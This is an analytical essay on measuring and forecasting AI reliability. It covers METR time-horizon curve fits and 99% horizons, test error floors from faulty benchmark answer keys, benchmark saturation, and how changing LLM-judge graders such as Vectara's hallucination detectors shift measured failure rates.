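$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}, \qquad t_p = h\,\big(\log_2(1/p)\big)^{1/k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6. The curve that passes through both of Opus 4.6's published horizons has a $k$ of 0.49. Its 99% horizon is $12 \text{ hours} \times 0.0145^{2.06}$, or about 7 seconds.

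All these curves approach 100% success as tasks become shorter, but real systems may keep a small failure rate, called a model error floor, even on tasks that should be very easy for them. METR modeled one by multiplying the logistic curve by 0.995, so that predicted success never exceeds 99.5%. Research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of attempts at trivial tasks inspired this figure, but METR says it did not consider the choice carefully. When this curve is adjusted to pass through the same two horizons, the 99% horizon is again about 7 seconds. With a floor of 2%, success never exceeds 98%, so there is no 99% horizon.

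| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Logistic | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Logistic with a 0.5% floor | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Logistic with a 2% floor | 12 hours | 70 minutes | None |

The last four curves agree exactly at 50% and 80%, and the data are not enough to determine which is right at 99%. Ord reports an even larger gap between curves fitted separately to METR's results, where the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. The logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance. Ord still calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

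### How failures on easy tasks bend the curve

The logistic figure of 19 seconds also depends heavily on a few failures on easy tasks. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most likely, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Each failure adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the curve's predicted chance of failure. This penalty is 0.7 if the curve predicted 50% success and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%, so one failure on a seemingly trivial task counts about as much as ten failures on tasks with even odds.

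Only a shallower curve, which predicts more failures on short tasks, can reduce such penalties. A shallower curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length. It also stays higher on long tasks, which moves the 50% point further out. Normally, failures on very long tasks would keep the curve low there, but the suite has no tasks above 30 hours.

METR tested this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The old and new curves cross between five and six hours, where both predict success about 60% of the time. Only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon in this test, probably because it was closest to the limit of the suite.

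The effect on the 99% horizon is much larger. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, making tasks 4.5 times shorter multiplies the odds of success by 4. The 99% horizon therefore rises about 12-fold, from 19 seconds to nearly 4 minutes. Even 4 minutes seems too short, because in the altered data the model never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes.

The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also flattened the curves. The old method penalized steep slopes, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons.

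METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve, including the Weibull, the 99.5% ceiling, rolling averages, and methods that give less weight to confident mistakes. Among the reasonable ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR also compared how well the curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating each model's slope separately adds more noise than information. The Weibull, the ceiling and METR's standard curve did almost as well.

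Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope predicts better on 11 of their 12 measures. METR's figures imply that it would give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes. Two minutes is probably a better guess than 19 seconds, since the shared slope is less affected by one model's odd failures. But their tests mostly measure accuracy in the middle of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian scored the horizons themselves only near 50% and 80%, and a curve could be accurate at both and still be badly wrong at 99%.

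### Does the hazard really fall during a task?

If an agent's hazard falls as it works, it is most likely to fail near the start, and a job that has gone well for an hour needs less supervision in the second hour. Hamilton's values of $k$ seem to support a falling hazard, but Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish one, because the same curve can arise when tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

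Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, and the agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of work on them, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 50%. The average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. Each extra hour reduces the success rate by a smaller proportion (30%, then 24%, then 19%), so the hazard appears to fall, even though it is constant within every task. This happens because the agent fails most of the longer hard tasks, so a growing share of its successes are on easy tasks.

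Zhao proves that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a logistic curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Opus 4.6 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Repeated runs can help tell these cases apart. With a constant hazard, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once, since the agent has to survive two hours of work either way. With a falling hazard, passing both short runs is harder, because the agent faces the risky start twice. A constant hazard would therefore make the horizon for four successes in a row four times shorter than the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which points towards a rising hazard.

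Zhao's analysis of METR's runs found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. On the original suite, the results for the five strongest models all suggested a hazard that rises over at least part of the task. The evidence from the newer suite is weaker. Three of five strong models showed the same pattern when Zhao compared runs from different batches, but none of ten models did when the analysis used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

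All of this assumes that the first hour of a long task resembles a one-hour task, which nobody can check with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths. An apparent rise in the hazard could also mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need to complete it. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

The mix of easy and hard tasks affects the 99% horizon whether the hazard rises or falls. In the example, the 99% horizon is nearly 6 minutes for easy tasks, 52 seconds for hard tasks and 90 seconds for an even mix. A company whose work is mostly of one kind could be off several-fold if it used the figure for the mix.

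### The dispute over 80% horizons

Jonas Moss's criticism in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* is also based on differences in difficulty. Moss fitted a model in which each task can be harder or easier than its length suggests, and found that difficulty varied widely among tasks of similar length, with a sizable share as hard for AI as tasks 22 times longer.

When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. What Moss calls the typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks. Suppose a model's chances on three tasks of the same length are 99%, 95% and 46%. Its chance on the middle task is well above 80%, but its average across the three is exactly 80%. For someone delegating a varied set of tasks,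 the marginal horizon is the relevant one.

Moss argued that METR was in effect reporting typical horizons, and that marginal horizons were about ten times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, while Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes.

Kwa replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, since it fits the curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, including hard ones. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's estimates were about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had also built a model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and calculates marginal horizons. For recent AI models, its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's published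 ones.

Barry guessed that Moss had counted errors in METR's time estimates as real differences in difficulty. A task that takes an hour but is listed at ten minutes will look unusually hard for its length. Moss accepted that METR's figures were not typical horizons but did not agree that they were marginal ones. Moss concluded that any estimate of an 80% horizon from the public data depends heavily on prior assumptions.

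Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument, so the claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long is not established. Still, two careful models of mostly the same data give 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten, even though there are far more failures to learn from at 80% than at 99%.

Moss's other point, that the data are not enough to tell the growth curves apart, has held up better. Three of the four curves reach a 50% horizon of one working month between November 2027 and September 2028, while the fourth levels off and almost never gets there. The first three reach a horizon of 125 years between December 2029 and July 2032. Requiring 80% success on all tasks instead of 50% delays the one-month date by about two years if growth is exponential and by 14 months if it follows Moss's accelerating quadratic curve. Kwa objected that most of the curves would probably fit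 the data from before 2023 poorly. Moss then added the older models and found little change in how the curves compared, although a single smooth trend did not fit the change of pace well.

### Has the gap widened?

If every model's curve had the same slope, all horizons would grow by the same factor, and METR would be right that the 99% horizon follows the others. The published figures suggest the slope has changed. The table combines METR's figures with those that tdo listed in August 2025. The figures for the two Opus models come from the newer suite.

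| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 42 minutes | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

On these figures, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened steadily. Extending the logistic curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. Oddly, this would mean that the 99% horizon halved in a year when the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon nearly fivefold.

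That is hard to believe, and there are good reasons to think the fits are wrong. Small changes to the analysis remove most of the widening for Opus 4.6. The ratio is 4.5 or less if all tasks under 15 minutes count as successes, about 5 with the shared slope, and 6 after METR's correction for errors in human times. Zhao refitted the original suite's results with a slightly different method, and the resulting slope for GPT-5 implies a ratio of 3.5, below the published figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low $k$ because its 50% horizon was so much more impressive than its 80% horizon, but Hamilton's estimate of $k$ was similar to those for other agents.

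Hamilton's fits also support METR's expectation more directly. Ord reports that $k$ changed little as models improved, and that nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task. If $k$ is constant, every horizon grows at the same rate. The fits are therefore some evidence that the shape of the curve has been stable, and there is no solid evidence that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has really widened.

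A forecaster still can't assume that the 99% horizon will double every few months, because an error floor can stop it from tracking the 50% and 80% horizons while barely affecting them. If a model fails 2% of tasks regardless of their length, its other horizons could grow a thousandfold and it would still have no 99% horizon. When the floor is just below 1%, small changes in it have large effects on the 99% horizon. With a logistic slope of 0.6, close to that of Opus 4.6, reducing the floor from 0.9% to 0.5% would make the 99% horizon about 15 times longer. The 80% horizon would rise by less than 4% and the 50% horizon by about 1%, so METR's chart would hardly change.

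## Near the top of a benchmark: model errors or test errors?

A model error floor would produce benchmark failures that persist however much the models improve, and a faulty test does the same. If 3% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, a perfect system would score 97%, and the missing 3% is the test error floor. When the best scores on a benchmark level off at 96%, the remaining failures could come from the models, the test or both.

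Developers often stop using a benchmark before anyone finds out whether the remaining errors come from the model or the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) describes how this usually happens. A new benchmark has tasks on which current models score below 50%. Scores rise and then flatten, often at 90–95%, and developers then blame the remaining errors on the test and switch to a harder one. People forecasting failure rates lose the data when it would be most useful, because failure rates on the new test start above 50%, which reveals little about whether a model fails 5% or 0.5% of the time on the easier work people might give it.

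### How saturated are benchmarks?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how closely the top scores bunch together on 60 text benchmarks. Write $s_1$ for the best model's score, $s_5$ for the fifth best and $n$ for the number of questions. Their saturation index is

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

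$SE$ estimates how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance. The index falls from 1 toward 0 as the gap grows relative to $SE$. For a test of 1,000 questions with scores of 95% and 93%, $SE$ is about 6 points and the index is 0.89. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

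These counts depend on an unusual formula for the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced $n$ with its square root to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results. With the ordinary formula, $SE$ in the example shrinks to 1.1 points and the index drops to 0.03, which counts as low saturation. Across the 60 benchmarks, switching formulas barely changes their ranking by saturation (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stay in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for establishing that half of them are saturated. It also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark with five models bunched at 40% looks as saturated as one with five bunched at 95%. The researchers call bunching far below the true ceiling "stagnation" and note that better models may end it.

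Most of the design features examined made little difference to saturation. Private tests were as saturated as public ones, although the sample included only four private tests. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice, and varied wording did no better than templates. Multilingual tests looked less saturated, mainly because they were newer (33 months old on average, compared with 49 for English-only tests). Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. So were tests with more questions, though this follows partly from the formula, since a larger $n$ makes $SE$ smaller. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

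When models' scores are close together, their ranking and the slope of a trend line fitted to them are mostly noise. The top five models on Humanity's First Exam, for instance, scored within about two points of one another. Published comparisons rarely show how large the noise is. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

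### The test error floor

Let $e$ be the share of tasks that are faulty and count as failures whatever the model does, and let $f$ be the model's failure rate on the sound tasks. The measured failure rate is

$$m = e + (1-e)f$$

If $e$ is 3% and the true failure rate falls from 4% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 6.9% to 4.0%. A fourfold improvement looks like less than a twofold one. The distortion grows as the model gets better:

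| True failure rate | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 18.5% | 10.8% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.5% |

Each generation of this model fails half as often as the one before, but the measured failure rate falls by 42% at the first step and by only 12% at the last. A forecaster could easily conclude that improvement is stopping and that the model will always fail about 3% of the time. An office with 10,000 similar invoices a year would then plan for 300 mistakes, when the latest model would make about 50 and the next one fewer.

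The opposite mistake is to attribute every failure to faulty tasks. The formula gives the same result if $e$ and $f$ are swapped, so a measured rate of 4.0% could mean that 3% of the tasks are faulty and the model fails 1% of the rest, or that 1% are faulty and the model fails 3% of the rest. Someone has to read the failed tasks to distinguish these cases, because a longer series of scores would level off in the same way whether the cause was faulty tasks or a permanent minimum in the model's error rate.

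### What audits of failed questions have found

In early 2025, Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty questions in fifteen older benchmarks. They gave the questions, or a random sample of them, to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information or had several defensible answers. One question asked whether a baby in a photograph was wearing socks, but the photograph did not show whether it was. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, were faulty, and the best models at the time failed about 5% of the set. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the failures.

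But the other failures were real model errors. The researchers called the cleaned tests "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score should be possible, and on most of them no model got one. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Today's models may no longer make this mistake, but developers who had dismissed the last few percent as noise were overlooking it.

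On four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was higher than the models' reported failure rate. This can happen because a model may give the same wrong answer as the key, or guess the intended answer to an ambiguous question. Only faulty questions that were scored as failures belong in $e$. An analyst who subtracts all the faulty questions will underestimate the model's failure rate, and may get a negative number.

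Researchers are still finding errors in well-known tests. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. According to one wrong key, importing a Chinese-made entertainment system lowers both US net exports and GDP, whereas the models answered that GDP would not change. These 63 wrong keys alone give every model a measured error rate of at least 1.2%. Wrong keys probably account for more errors than that, because many of them don't lead all twelve models to agree on a different answer. Experts had already corrected 85 keys in the set, and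 all twelve models' answers differed from the original key on only 34 of those questions.

Other audits use an AI model to check the answer keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions from a medical test and raised 136 objections. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, upheld 125 of them. Removing those 125 questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and hardly changed their order. DeepSeek V4 Flash's failure rate fell from 13.2% to 10.1%. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because 552 of the 612 questions were ones that all the models had missed or on which the four leading models disagreed, so faulty questions that the models happened to pass mostly stayed in the test. Clinicians have not yet confirmed the objections.

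Few of the medical keys were plainly wrong. The reviewers upheld 60 objections to questions on which the leading models disagreed. Of these, 4 concerned wrong keys and 2 concerned outdated ones. In the other 54 cases, the question was ambiguous or flawed, or another answer was just as good. Removing such questions makes the test fairer, but real requests can be ambiguous too, so a model may look more reliable on a cleaned test than it is in actual use.

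Hard tests can have much higher error rates. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the original estimate of the benchmark's error rate as 7% to 10%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the company corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. Scores from before and after this correction do not belong on the same trend line.

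### Tests built from what models fail

When a benchmark saturates, its makers can create a harder one by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. This also increases the share of faulty questions, and the increase is larger when the models used for screening are better. Suppose that 30 of a test's 1,000 questions are faulty, and that a model fails all of those and 4% of the other 970. It fails about 69 questions in total, and a new test made from them would be 44% faulty. If the model fails only 1% of the sound questions, the new test would be 76% faulty.

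Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs for testing image classifiers. Two groups of researchers had already had people relabel its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could apply different screens and count the wrong labels among the remaining images. According to the main relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among images that one common classifier got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Each time a stricter screen halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were correctly labeled pictures of a single object, which is what a hard test should contain.

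Careful checking by people may prevent this. For ImageNet-A, a test of images that one type of classifier got wrong, annotators then selected clear pictures of single objects. In Guo's audit, about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. The classifiers also had only 200 labels to choose from instead of 1,000, which seems to weaken the effect. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still had no correct label among the accepted answers. However, a high share of faulty items does not always distort scores much. When Guo scored models against corrected labels, the best model's accuracy on those images changed by only about one point, and no top-ten model moved more than two places.

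Guo lists Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) among the benchmarks that only included questions all current models failed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The Center for AI Safety built it with the company Scale AI, which describes it as 2,500 of the toughest questions across many subjects, chosen after reviewers removed those that a web search could easily answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of HLE's text-only questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%. Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, answering a question on metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard.

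The makers have since cleaned and refined the questions with help from research communities. The result, HLE-Diamond, has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Its HLE results covered 2,158 text-only questions, while HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. Cleaning alone could also change scores substantially. Suppose 15% of the old questions were faulty, a model got no credit on them, and none of the new questions are faulty. If the model answers 70% of sound questions correctly, its score would rise from 59.5% to 70% without any improvement in the model.

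Screening can also make progress look faster by lowering the starting point. A model with an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly would fail about 100 of them on a single attempt. If those 100 became the new test, the model's recorded score would be 0%, but on a second attempt it would score about 50%, and so would a new model of exactly the same ability. Some of the early gains on such a test may therefore come from bad luck during screening. Testers can remove this effect by running the original models again before they publish a starting score.

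Testers can also make a test harder by removing questions that models always get right, which lowers scores as any shift towards harder tasks does. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. The company still runs all 70 problems and reports that score separately, so forecasters can continue a trend on the full set.

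### Extending a line near the top

Suppose that the best model fails 10% of a test one year and 5% the next. One forecaster could extend the success rate in a straight line. A second could extend the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which underlies the S-curves in METR's and Epoch AI's methods. The odds rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. A third could assume that the failure rate will keep halving, and a fourth that only the part of it above a 3% floor will keep shrinking by the same factor each year.

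| What the forecaster extends | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 5% | 0% | Impossible |
| Log-odds | 10% | 5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Failure rate | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Failure rate above a 3% floor | 10% | 5% | 3.6% | 3.2% |

The table shows measured failure rates. A straight line fitted to success percentages soon predicts a success rate above 100%. Log-odds and failure rates give almost the same forecast near the top, because when nearly every attempt succeeds, halving the failures roughly doubles the odds of success. The choice between those two scales therefore matters much less than the floor on the failure rate.

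The last row also gives a user two very different forecasts, which fit the scores equally well. If the floor comes from errors in the test, the model's true failure rate in year 4 is about 0.17%, or 17 mistakes in 10,000 similar tasks. If it comes from the model's own errors, the rate is 3.2%, or about 320 mistakes.

Forecasters can estimate a floor for the error rate from the data instead of assuming one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves with adjustable ceilings to the scores of thousands of openly available models. Each curve estimated the score that 98% of models trained with a given amount of computing power should not exceed. The paper fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share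 of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On a test of hard mathematics problems, too many new models scored above the curve, and the apparent ceiling kept rising.

This is good evidence for short forecasts on some tests, but weaker evidence about the last few percent. The check covered only levels of computing power that the older models had already reached. At one typical level, the curves gave scores between 42% and 83%, well short of the top. A fitted ceiling also reflects both the test's faults and the models' weaknesses.

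Reading the failures is more direct, and near the top there are few to read. A model that fails 4% of a 1,000-question test leaves 40 questions to check. Suppose 30 of them are faulty, the other 10 are genuine mistakes by the model, and checks on a sample of the passes find no errors. The model's failure rate is then about 1%, but with only ten mistakes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.9%. A forecaster will need a larger test as well as a cleaner one to tell whether the next model has halved that rate.

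## When the grader changes

A grader has to separate a model's failures from its successes before anyone can audit the failures. An answer key does this for a multiple-choice test, but no key can list every acceptable summary, email or research plan. Testers usually have another AI model, the judge, grade such answers. They may give it the task, one answer and a list of criteria and ask for a score or a pass-or-fail verdict, or show it two answers and ask which is better. Some use a small model trained for a single check, such as whether a summary contains statements its source does not support.

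Scores can shift when a tester switches to a newer judge, or when the judge's developer updates it without changing its name. Changing a few words in the judge's instructions can also shift scores. To simulate an unannounced policy change, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same judge and 0–4 scale but instructed the judge to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. A judge that never changes can also become less accurate, because newer models make mistakes it wasn't built to catch.

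### How a judge's mistakes change the failure rate

Write $p$ for a system's true success rate, $g$ for the share of good answers that the judge passes and $b$ for the share of bad answers that it passes. The measured success rate is

$$q = p\,g + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose the system succeeds on 90% of tasks, and the judge passes 97% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The measured success rate is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 20% = 89.3%, so the measured failure rate is 10.7%. This is close to the true 10% only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If a better judge still passes 97% of good answers but only 5% of bad ones, the measured failure rate rises to 12.2%, although the system has not changed.

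| True success rate | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 20% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 97% | 5% | 12.2% |
| 99% | 97% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 97% | 5% | 3.9% |

Switching to a stricter judge can hide real progress. If the system's true failure rate fell from 10% to 8.5% while the tester adopted the better judge, the measured rate would rise from 10.7% to 10.8%.

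Keeping the first judge causes a different problem because it understates improvement. When the true failure rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the measured rate falls less than threefold, from 10.7% to 3.8%. Most of the remaining measured failures are good answers that the judge wrongly fails. Even a perfect system would appear to fail 3% of the time, much as it would lose points on a test with errors in its answer key.

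### Correcting a measured score

A tester who knows $g$ and $b$ can solve the equation for the true success rate:

$$p = \frac{q-b}{g-b}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which statisticians also use to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the third row of the table, the formula gives (96.23 − 20) / (97 − 20) = 99%, the correct value.

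People have to grade a sample of answers to estimate $g$ and $b$, and for strong systems a small error in $g$ greatly changes the corrected failure rate. If the tester estimates $g$ at 98% instead of 97%, the corrected failure rate is 2.3% instead of 1%. At 96%, the corrected success rate is 100.3%, which is impossible. Grading 500 good answers by hand gives $g$ to within about 1.5 percentage points. At a success rate of 99%, an error in $g$ distorts the result 99 times as much as an equal error in $b$, so testers should spend most of their grading effort on good answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a method for dividing the sample between good and bad answers.

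*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when $g$ and $b$ are close. If a judge passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score. The version in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explicitly requires the judge to do better than random guessing.

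A reported failure rate of zero is also a problem, because the correction has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. For one batch, the judge reported no failures, and the paper concludes that only independent data, such as human grades, could put a limit on the true rate.

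The most questionable step in estimating a trend is using one calibration for several generations of models, because this assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. With only 70 similar pairs, the rate for similar pairs could be anywhere from 77% to 93%. The paper's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, but not for the possibility that the rates differ between parts of the data.

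### A leaderboard that changed its detector

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) gives a rare chance to separate the effect of a new grader from changes in the models. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, asks each model to summarize a set of short articles. It uses its own detector to estimate how many summaries contain a hallucination, meaning a statement that the article does not support. In 2024, Vectara replaced the first detector, HHEM-1.0, with HHEM-2.1.

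The table compares the rates on the November 2023 board with those that Vectara listed in April 2025.

| Model | HHEM-1.0 | HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

Both leaderboards use the same 831 articles. For all six models, the average summary length and the share of articles summarized match to the last decimal, so Vectara almost certainly regraded stored summaries. The differences therefore come from the detector. Changing it cut GPT-4's rate by 40% and doubled Claude 2's, so no single multiplier would convert the old scores into new ones.

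A forecaster who compared GPT-4's 3.0% hallucination rate from 2023 with the 1.5% listed for the newer GPT-4o in 2025 would conclude that OpenAI had halved the rate. When the new detector is used for both models, the rate falls from 1.8% to 1.5%, a difference of two or three summaries.

Even the direction of a trend can depend on the detector. In May 2024, Vectara's *HHEM* update reported that GPT-4o hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4 Turbo (3.7% against 2.5%), and suggested that OpenAI had traded some ability for speed and cost. With the second detector, GPT-4o hallucinated slightly less than GPT-4 Turbo (1.5% against 1.7%). This reversal is weaker evidence than the table because Vectara may have used new summaries for one of the two models, and the gap with the second detector is only about two summaries.

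Vectara had good reasons to change detectors. HHEM-1.0 could process only 512 tokens (word fragments), and it missed obvious errors. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announcement describes a summary that named a film's director and writers when the source mentioned neither. On a scale where 1 means fully consistent with the source, the first detector scored the summary 0.98 and the second scored it 0.26. Keeping the old detector would have kept scores comparable over time, but it would have continued to miss such errors.

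The effects of the leaderboard's next change can't be separated in the same way. In late 2025, Vectara switched to a set of more than 7,700 articles, some of them far longer, and rewrote the instructions to the models. Hallucination rates rose sharply, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 above 10%. According to dev.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* page, the leaderboard now uses a newer detector, HHEM-2.3.

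A new detector could account for some of the rise. On one set of summaries, Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source A Deep Dive* found that HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76% of hallucinated summaries, while the free version of HHEM-2.1 caught at most 38%. If 5% of a model's summaries were hallucinated and neither detector raised false alarms, the free version would report no more than 1.9% and HHEM-2.3 at least 3.8%. But the old leaderboard used the commercial version of HHEM-2.1, so the real effect may have been smaller. Vectara attributes the higher rates to the harder articles, but nobody can say how much each change contributed without regrading the old summaries with the new detector.

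### How a fixed judge gets worse

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on summaries that people had checked. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good summaries it passes and the share of bad ones it fails, so guessing would score 50%.

| Who wrote the summaries | HHEM-1.0 | HHEM-2.1, free version | GPT-4o as judge |
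|---|---|---|---|
| Models from before ChatGPT | 78.9% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral | 53.4% | 64.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5, Vicuna and WizardLM | 56.5% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Ten later models, on articles chosen to be hard | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.9% |

HHEM-1.0 worked fairly well on old models' summaries but hardly better than guessing on newer ones. The sets also differ in their articles and human graders, so the age of the models may not be the only cause. But GPT-4o did about as well on the second set as on the first, which suggests that the second set was not simply harder to grade. The last row is a less fair test, because that set was built from articles on which detectors, including HHEM-2.1, disagreed.

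Balanced accuracy also shows whether the correction formula would work, because the formula divides by $g - b$, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For HHEM-1.0, $g - b$ drops from 0.58 on the oldest summaries to 0.07 on the second set. Dividing by 0.07 would multiply any error in the measured rate by about 15.

### Several judges, the same answers

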